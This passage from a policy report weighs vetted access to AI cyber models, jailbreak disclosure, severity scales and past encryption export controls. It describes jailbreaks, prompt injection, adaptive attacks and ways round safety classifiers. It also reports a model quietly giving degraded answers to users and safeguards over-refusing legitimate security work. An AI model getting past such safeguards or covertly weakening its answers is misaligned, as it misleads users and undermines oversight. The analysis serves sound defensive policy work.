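| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
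| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Much of the delay comes before the people who maintain an open-source program hear about the flaw. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real. Only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers, partly because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report more. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 directly, without outside review, and warns that some may be false alarms.

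VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes. Cornelißen traced the difference to two ways of counting. Anthropic's ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed", while the total of 629 includes patches that maintainers released without replying to the report.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an Anthropic finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. The roughly 1,670 duplicates in the ledger therefore don't support VulnCheck's further inference that other people were finding the flaws first. VulnCheck's broader complaint still has some force, because even on the higher count, maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

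If thousands of confirmed flaws are already waiting for someone to report or fix them, having more people search the same programs would mostly add to the backlog. This weakens the claim that restricting Mythos left many open-source flaws unrepaired.

Companies can patch flaws much faster in their own code than in code maintained by volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, businesses used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the businesses owning the code and not having to wait for a volunteer to fix it. They were using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, so a firm outside Glasswing could still patch many flaws.

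### The race between patches and attacks

In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average covers only flaws that were patched quickly, so the typical wait is probably much longer.

By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic plans to use a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period pressures slow maintainers to patch sooner, but some will still have no patch when attackers can read the details.

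Attackers may find a flaw themselves before it is published, or identify it by comparing a program before and after a patch. Once a patch is out, users remain open to attack until they install it, and Anthropic's count does not show how many have done so.

Suppose an attacker needs five days to turn a new patch into a working exploit. A company that installs patches within three days is safe from that exploit, but a hospital that takes 30 days is exposed for 25. Giving the hospital a model that is better at finding flaws would help in this case only if the hospital used it to test and install patches faster.

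Now suppose that wider release of the model also cuts the attacker's time from five days to one. The hospital's exposure rises from 25 days to 29, and the company, which was safe before, is exposed for two days. In this example, wider access leaves both worse off unless it also helps them install patches faster.

Attackers are known to have exploited few of the flaws that Anthropic has helped make public. By early November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found attacks exploiting only two of the flaws listed. One was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and the other was in a file-sharing program.

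VulnCheck takes this low number as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic implied. But the number would also be low if private reporting worked as intended and users patched in time. Some attacks will have gone unnoticed, and the 442 entries leave out every flaw whose details are still secret. The low number therefore doesn't show whether the restriction prevented attacks or was never needed.

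### Small open-source projects

Volunteers, many of them short of time, maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on. Some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they have time to design patches. The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, shows why.

In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos. Cornelißen recounts that only one was a security flaw, and it was minor. According to VulnCheck, curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly, because it was receiving so many reports from all sources.

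A maintainer in this position needs more help checking reports and writing patches than finding bugs, and would still have to review any patches a model wrote. The Hacker News cites research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems.

Anthropic offers maintainers some help without giving them the model. In October it launched a free scanning service that sends reports as soon as Anthropic's strongest models produce them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company's staff could not keep up with checking the results. Projects that join therefore get reports sooner but have to check the findings themselves.

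The service suits the projects that need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as built for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. The service favours established software with many users, and new projects do not typically qualify. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people per scan, but the smallest maintainers have to find their own tools. Some of them might get other support, since SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic has also put $35 million in Claude credits into a fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

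### Firms outside the chosen group

Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. By May, Palo Alto's latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Its customers benefit, but a smaller competitor that Anthropic did not choose cannot search its own products for vulnerabilities the same way.

Axios described AI companies' power to choose which defenders get access as a new source of advantage in cybersecurity, where talent and data used to matter most. It left open whether firms with access would build products that others could not match. If they did, customers of the excluded firms would have weaker protection, and a few AI companies would influence which security firms survive.

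The loss is smaller for organisations that mainly use other people's software. A local bank that runs Windows and Firefox gets the fixes without using Mythos itself. The bank loses more if it depends on programs its own staff wrote or equipment they set up in an unusual way, because no Glasswing partner will examine those.

In June, Anthropic acknowledged part of this gap and said that later expansions would prioritise more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. It also planned to offer Mythos-level abilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks, and began doing so in October.

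### Countries outside the United States

RUSI argues that restricting access in the name of national security excludes "all countries other than the US". This is accurate for the June order, which barred every foreign national, but too strong for vetted access in general. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing included organisations in more than 15 countries, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

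But foreign defenders have less reliable access than American ones, because a US agency can end it. RUSI expects other governments to respond by developing their own models or relying more on open-weight ones. It points to a British industry group planning a "fully sovereign" model, and to Latam-GPT in Latin America. These examples show demand for independence, but they are weak evidence that the restrictions created it. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, before Anthropic restricted Mythos.

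Defenders who use open-weight models to avoid depending on a provider may get a weaker tool, since these models have lagged the best hosted ones on hacking tasks by about 4 to 7 months. They may also end up relying on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. RUSI warns that American restrictions could give China influence in countries that can no longer count on American companies.

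Business leaders in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* worried more about losing AI models without warning than about how good the models were. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the company IO, asked what it means to depend on a tool that someone can switch off overnight. Mayur Upadhyaya of APIContext said companies should treat AI models as outside dependencies, as they do cloud providers.

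The article describes "widespread disruption" from the June shutdown but gives no measure of it, such as the number of security teams affected or repairs postponed. Alex Stamos acknowledged that few companies had come to depend on Fable 5 by then. The longer-lasting effect may be to make security teams more cautious. A team that expects to lose a model at short notice has to maintain a second one or avoid relying on either. Vetted access causes less of this problem if the provider publishes its rules and gives notice before changing them.

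### What the public models refuse

A model's safeguards can block defenders' work even when they have access to the model. According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch involved a switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This was a minor inconvenience for most customers, especially as they still got an answer.

However, the figure is a poor measure of the effect on security work because it is a share of all sessions, most of which probably had nothing to do with security. If security work made up 3% of sessions and the classifiers diverted all of it, the total could still be below 5%. The figure also counts honest and hostile requests together, so it is not a false alarm rate. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be diverted.

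Four months later, Anthropic described a much larger effect on this kind of work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work" and that Anthropic is trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code.

Anthropic tested its safeguards at different levels of access with 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, according to The Hacker News. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest vetted tier, they still blocked 46 tasks. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards.

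The tasks were probably mostly offensive, since Red Team Access differs from Defense Access mainly in allowing authorised test attacks. So the result does not mean that Defense Access blocks 92% of defensive work. But defenders do need test attacks, because a controlled break-in can reveal weaknesses that reading code does not. Anthropic offers individual applicants only Defense Access, so an independent researcher cannot get help with such tasks, however good their record, while an employee of an approved company can.

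### When a small group is enough

The best argument for giving a model to only a few defenders is that their fixes protect other people too. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer, including people who could never have used Mythos. Anthropic chose launch partners whose systems it described as "a very large portion" of what attackers around the world can target. Opening Mythos to thousands of other organisations would not have sped up Mozilla's patches, and it would have given more attackers a chance to gain access to the model.

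The argument for restricting access is strongest while attackers have no comparable model. A hospital with a flaw in its home-made billing program loses fairly little by waiting, as long as criminals can't find the flaw either. Once criminals have a similar model, they can search thousands of neglected programs like this one. No Glasswing partner will repair these programs, so each month the hospital goes without a good tool becomes more dangerous.

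Since early November, anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks. For some kinds of attack, withholding Mythos 5 from a hospital now does much less to hold back the hospital's attackers. The hospital could run Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, but it would need suitable hardware and staff who know how to use the model. Many hospitals have neither, while a criminal group needs only a few skilled members.

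Wider access also helps only if the people who receive it can act on what they find. A company that owns its code and employs programmers can repair a flaw the same day, but a volunteer with 200 unread reports cannot, and may benefit more from money or help from other programmers. The average number of flaws found per user is therefore a poor guide to who should get a model next.

Glasswing's record doesn't fully support either side. In October, six months after the programme began, Anthropic (2026) said that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It responded by adding engineers who work on site with the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and by expanding access to models. This fits the evidence on patches, which suggests that most defenders need help fixing flaws as much as they need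 a better way to find them.

Anthropic also shares some of Mythos 5's ability without giving access to the model itself. Claude Security, which is open to Enterprise customers, now uses Mythos 5 to scan code they own. SecurityWeek reported that customers receive a description of each flaw, ratings of its severity and a suggested fix, but cannot ask the model anything else. A person must approve any repair. This gives firms outside the vetted programme much of the benefit. However, an attacker could try to submit someone else's code, so the service's safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can tell who owns the code.

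## How software security handles flaws, and how AI models differ

When Mythos finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker fixes it and sends the fix to all users. After Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government instead stopped people from using the model. If a jailbreak is like any other software flaw, the government should have given Anthropic time to fix it. The comparison holds for much of what security engineers do, but it is weakest for repairs, because a developer can't delete a jailbreak the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code.

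### What access control protects

Access control is central to software security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for securing shared computers. The best known is least privilege, which gives each user and program only the permissions needed for the job. Under this principle, a payroll clerk can read salaries but cannot alter the program that pays them, and that program cannot open the company's email. A thief who steals the clerk's password can do only what the clerk was permitted to do.

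The principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every request for access, not just the first. A provider that checks a customer's passport once and then ignores the account for a year falls well short of this. A provider that runs classifiers on every prompt sent to its hosted model comes closer.

The payroll rules protect a salary file, and the company that owns the file decides who needs to see it. A limit on who may use an AI model mostly protects computers that belong to other people, and the provider can rarely tell what a customer's job requires. For example, Anthropic wrote in a July post on Fable 5's safeguards that authorised test attacks differ from harmful ones only in who is doing the work and on whose authority. It planned to block requests for these attacks until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust.

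Restricting access to flawed software rarely replaces fixing it. A company that learns of a flaw in its payroll program may disconnect the program from the internet before a patch is available, but it still installs the patch once it is released. The main exceptions are machines that nobody can patch, such as a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer supports its software. Engineers isolate the scanner from the rest of the network and keep using it.

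### Secrecy and disclosure

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system's design should not be secret. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captured the equipment. The secret should be a key, because an army can change a key quickly but can't redesign its cipher each time a copy is stolen.

A safety classifier has no secret key that can be replaced if it leaks. Anthropic has published a long list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, and the list alone does little to help an attacker. But the classifiers work partly because attackers don't know which wordings get past them. Someone who discovers such a wording can tell thousands of others, and the company then has to retrain the classifier, which takes much longer than changing a password.

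Such safeguards can still be worth having. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested comparing the cost of defeating a protection with the resources of the likely attacker, and current safeguards differ widely by that measure. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for under $300.

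Outsiders who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately, wait while it prepares a patch, and then publish the details. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The usual 90-day deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report and gives users some protection before attackers can read the details. In June 2026, by contrast, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two products, according to a source at the company.

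The custom works less well for jailbreaks, even when no government is rushing the process. Drawing on experience as the head of FAR.AI, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

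Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A software researcher can pressure a slow company by publishing a flaw after 90 days, but a researcher bound by such an agreement may lose that option. Companies have a reason for secrecy, because a published jailbreak can work on every account until someone repairs the safeguard. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a company repaired a serious weakness or merely decided that it was minor.

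### Patches and withdrawals

Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, is an example of a flaw repaired at its source. It was in Log4j, a free component that a very large number of programs used to keep logs. Log4j acted on certain commands in the text it recorded, so a stranger who got a server to log the right text could make the server fetch and run a program. The volunteers who maintained Log4j disabled that feature and then removed it. Their first fix was incomplete, and they needed several releases that month, but a server with the final version ignores such commands however the attacker words them.

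Companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to help decide which flaws to fix first. It rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs a password, and how much damage the attack does. Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, scored 10, but nobody banned Log4j, because a patch was available within days and too many organisations depended on the component.

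Software makers sometimes withdraw products they no longer want to repair. Adobe stopped supporting Flash Player, which ran animations and games in web browsers, at the end of 2020 after years of security flaws. It had given users more than three years' notice. Governments also ban software because they distrust its supplier. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited new sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, but let the company keep updating existing customers' copies for about three months.

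Emergency shutdowns are rarer. In January 2024, attackers were breaking into organisations through remote-access products made by Ivanti, and had found ways round its temporary protections. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies about two days to disconnect the products. Agencies could reset, update and then reconnect them.

CISA's Ivanti order is probably the closest software precedent for the order against Fable 5, but the two cases differ. Attackers were already using the Ivanti flaws, whereas the government has published no evidence that anyone had used the Fable 5 bypass in an attack. CISA's order also applied only to federal agencies, and it protected the same agencies that lost the product. Fable 5's customers lost a working tool to make other people safer.

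### Why a jailbreak is harder to repair

For many years, SQL injection was one of the most common ways to attack a website. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and a careless programmer may build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor typed part of a command, the database may carry it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

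Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) not to expect a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. A language model has no separate channel for data, so an email it is summarising arrives mixed with its instructions. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands in it, but this only makes an attack less likely to work. The centre therefore recommends designing the rest of the system on the assumption that someone will confuse the model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

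Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop jailbreaks, because the harmful instruction comes from the user. The developer wants the model to obey some user requests and refuse others, but the two may be impossible to tell apart by their wording, as with Amazon's "fix this code".

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attacks got past all 12, and most succeeded over 90% of the time. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, found that all 39 models it tested did worse under jailbreak attack than in ordinary safety tests.

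There is also a theoretical argument that the problem is permanent. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a security practitioner, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, while a guardrail has a limited number of rules. But even if there is always a phrasing that works, it may be hard to find, and the answer may not be useful to the attacker.

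A fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, whereas some servers were still running vulnerable versions of Log4j years after its maintainers fixed the flaw. Open-weight models lack this advantage because a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### The safety margin

Since developers cannot separate safe requests from dangerous ones exactly, they have to decide which mistakes to make. Anthropic's safety margin is a deliberate choice to block too much. Its July post sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless:

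| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
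| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, though the margin catches some by mistake |

A margin helps a classifier catch disguised requests. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and an undisguised request for a chain of exploits would score 90. An attacker disguises the request as a programming exercise, which lowers its score to 60. If the classifier blocks only requests that score above 70, it lets this one through. If it blocks everything above 30, it stops the attacker but also blocks an ordinary debugging request that scores 40.

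Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets little or no further than the margin, and wrote on 30 June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor. The category is useful, but a company that wants to keep selling its model has an incentive to call a jailbreak minor.

The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report is the closest equivalent to a patch in the June affair. It blocks the reported technique almost every time, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Unlike the Log4j patch, which removed the feature that attackers used, the classifier leaves Fable 5's ability to find flaws intact. It detects one way of asking the model to use that ability, so a sufficiently different request might still succeed.

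A good software patch also causes users little disruption, while the new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Some of the work it now blocks falls into categories that Anthropic considers benign or low-risk. This is like fixing a software flaw partly by disabling a feature that the company wanted customers to have.

Fable 5's filters were already strict at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described them as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks while writing about them for the newsletter, a classifier fired and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over.

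Users at least knew when this happened, but when they asked for help training advanced language models, Anthropic at first made Fable 5's answers worse without telling them. Understanding AI reports that researchers objected so strongly that within days the company switched to openly handing these requests to Opus 4.8. A programmer who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may put faulty code into a product, whereas after a refusal they could try another tool.

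Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new test of how well refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. It scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything can't get the top score. Such an index doesn't show how wide a safety margin should be, because that depends on how much harm could result when a model fails to refuse a harmful request.

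Anthropic's line between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws is also hard to apply. A classifier that reads a request often has to decide, before anyone has found the flaw, whether only Fable 5 could find it. The answer changes whenever another developer releases a better model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In the same July post, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Each jailbreak is scored on four axes.

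| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | A public tool or weaker model does the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
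| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | Already public |

Two of the axes concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain measures whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponisation measures how good the attacker must be at using language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only an expert can pick out the two real ones, the attacker still has to be an expert.

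The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes to get a provisional level. The final level can't be lower than this, but it can be higher if, for example, the developer can't block the jailbreak soon or the jailbreak reveals a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples of jailbreak ratings. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

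Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could. The jailbreak would have been severe, because the attacker could not have found the flaw otherwise. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the capability gain and the final score would both be zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10 because CVSS measures what a flaw would do to a server that still has it, and an unpatched server is as exposed as ever. The CJS scale instead measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. A company deciding whether to update its servers needs the CVSS score, but an official deciding whether to restrict a model needs something closer to CJS.

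The discoverability axis fits badly with Kerckhoffs's principle. A secret jailbreak is less urgent than a public one, so the score can reasonably influence how fast a developer responds. But the underlying weakness is the same, and someone else may soon find it. For this reason, some engineers who used DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme for rating threats, gave every flaw the maximum discoverability score.

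### Criticism and rival scales

Resilient Cyber welcomes the CJS scale as a start but says it leaves out where people use the model. Someone who jailbreaks a shop's customer service chatbot may get it to write an insult. The same technique used on an agent that controls a company's servers could shut the company down. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the article predicts that most organisations won't adjust a general score to their own circumstances.

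According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws in ordinary software on CVSS severity scores. It now considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed to them and whether they could automate the attack. The article also cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

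The CJS scale repeats part of this mistake. None of its four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak in a real attack. Yet when Anthropic explained in June how it would respond to the most severe jailbreaks, its example was a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks. The scorer can raise the level for such a case, but the scale has no rule for doing so.

Resilient Cyber also objects that AI companies are writing the scale for scoring flaws in their own models. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common web security risks, which is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the AI companies do have a conflict of interest.

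0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a quite different method. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 based on how many companies' models a technique affects, how many topics it works on and how faithfully the model carries out the forbidden request. The formula doesn't include capability gain, so a trick that made every major chatbot repeat a well-known tutorial could score high on 0DIN's scale and zero on Anthropic's. 0DIN's approach is reasonable for a company that wants to know how easily its refusals fail, but it is a poor guide to whether the public is in danger.

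In November, Ferreira (2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system is similar to Anthropic's draft and grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and how easily someone can deploy them. A shared industry scale would reduce confusion but would not address Resilient Cyber's objection about independence.

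Whoever owns the scale, someone has to measure capability gain, and Riegler and colleagues collect evidence that testers often get this wrong. In research they cite, jailbroken models lost as much as 92% of their accuracy on reasoning tasks, so a model that no longer refuses requests may not be useful either. In another study, AI judges still counted most answers as successful jailbreaks after researchers had removed all the facts and left only a malicious tone. Tests can also underestimate risk, since some small models that look safe in simple tests fail badly against attacks designed for them.

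### When a score could justify a ban

In June, governments had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak, and they still don't. Europe has the same problem. Riegler and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand hostile manipulation but does not specify how well they must do so, and that the Commission already has the power to restrict general-purpose models.

The CJS scale would be most useful for ruling out bans. If a jailbreak scores zero, as Amazon's finding probably would have, banning the model over it prevents almost no harm. Officials could fairly have objected that the technique might unlock much more than Amazon had tried, but testers could have checked this by using it on harder tasks, such as building a chain of exploits or finding a flaw that no other model finds, and scoring the results.

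A high score alone does not justify a ban, because it leaves out how quickly the developer can fix the problem and what honest users would lose in the meantime. Suppose someone finds a CJS-4 jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic can block it within a day by widening the safety margin so that every security question goes to Opus 4.8. Defenders would lose the better model for that work, but hundreds of millions of other people could keep using Fable 5 as before. Shutting it down for everyone would add little protection. If the jailbreak also worked through ordinary coding requests, as Amazon's did, Anthropic might have to divert much of its customers' programming too, and the case for a brief shutdown would be stronger.

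A score can fall because defenses have improved or because criminals have acquired a dangerous new tool. In Anthropic's example, Log4Shell's score would fall to zero because scanners can now find the flaw and defenders know how to fix it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's skill at such attacks would give attackers less now than it would have in June. That has not made the world safer, but a ban on Mythos 5 would now prevent less harm. An official who restricts a model because of its score should therefore set a date to measure the score again.

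Neither the company threatened with a ban nor the agency that wants to impose it should decide the score alone. An independent laboratory could compare the restricted model with public ones and publish the scores for each axis without revealing the prompts. Outsiders would then know what the government believed the jailbreak added, and could debate that instead of whether a jailbreak had happened.

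## Earlier export controls on encryption and hacking tools

Governments had previously restricted dual-use software to improve security. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of strong encryption, and in 2013, 41 countries agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. Critics of the June 2026 directive cited both cases as warnings.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, US law put most encryption software on the same list as weapons, and companies needed the State Department's approval to export it. Mass-market programs were much easier to export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

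A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes a student who broke such a key in January 1996 with one $83,000 computer. The computer tested more than 830,000 keys a second, so the search would take at most 15 days, and it found the right key in eight. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same machine would have needed about 300 trillion trillion times as long to try every 128-bit key, the length Netscape offered in the American version of its browser.

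According to the Council's committee, the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which intelligence officials accepted they could not stop forever, and to watch and influence what companies were building. Much of the world's communication was still unencrypted, and McNamara (1999), the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that lifting the controls at once would deprive the agency of crucial information. The NSA also learned what companies were selling, to whom and for what purpose by reviewing products before export.

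The committee thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign rivals built encryption into ordinary programs. Critics pointed to a survey that counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But when the committee read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products, it found basic mistakes, such as a British product that accepted a single-character key. The committee also noted that few Americans used encryption either, so the controls could not fully explain its slow spread abroad. The controls did not stop major powers from making their own encryption.

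The controls also weakened security inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. Netscape's free download had to use weak keys because foreigners could download it. Most Americans chose it over the stronger boxed version for convenience. The committee also heard about a break-in at a multinational company's customer support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made encryption hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

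### Zimmermann, Bernstein and the end of the controls

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and prosecuting Zimmermann would not have brought them back. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over a possible illegal export, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

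The rules were also hard to apply consistently. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that exporting the same programs on a disk required a licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the US Constitution. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court decided to rehear the case and never ruled on it, because the government loosened its rules first. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that courts in California and Ohio treated encryption source code as protected speech.

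President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's control in late 1996. In January 2000 the department let companies export most products, with keys of any length, after a single review. The main exceptions were exports to a few countries, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

Two former NSA directors later said that the agency had coped well. In *Former national security officials urge government to embrace rise of encryption*, a 2015 Washington Post article, Mike McConnell said of the 1990s, "We lost," but added that the NSA's signals intelligence had since been better than ever. According to Business Insider's *Even the former boss of the NSA thinks encryption backdoors are a bad idea*, Michael Hayden said that the agency had turned to other methods, including bulk collection and metadata (records of who contacted whom). Both men were arguing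 for strong encryption at the time, and neither could show how much more the NSA would have learned if the controls had stayed. But their accounts suggest that McNamara's warning was too pessimistic.

### The attacks of 2015

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Its early versions included "export-grade" modes with deliberately weak keys, to comply with the American rules. Browsers eventually stopped requesting these modes, but many websites still accepted them.

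*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes how an attack called FREAK exploited leftover support for export-grade encryption. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wifi, intercepts a browser's request for a normal connection and asks the website for an export-grade one instead. The website replies with a 512-bit key. A key of this type is weak despite its length because attackers can break it by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key. The browser should reject a weak key it never requested, but a programming error made many browsers accept it.

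The researchers' collaborators could break such a key within hours on rented computers. Many servers reused one key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance and then impersonate the website. More than a quarter of servers offering encrypted web connections still supported the weak keys.

A second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than an error in the browser. A website signed the key material it sent, but the signature did not cover which mode the website had chosen, so an attacker could pass off export-grade material as normal. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Most of these sites used one of the same two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

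Both papers describe attacks that researchers demonstrated, and neither reports that criminals had used them. Each attack also needed another flaw in addition to the old modes. Even so, the export rules had created a danger that outlasted them by 15 years. Adrian and colleagues point out that the government had meant for only the NSA to be able to break these keys, but by 2015 a group of academics could.

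*The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* (Heninger and Halderman, 2016) follows the same history to a third attack, DROWN, which researchers disclosed in 2016. Repairs took time, and by then about 1% of servers still supported the export-grade mode behind Logjam, according to Threatpost.
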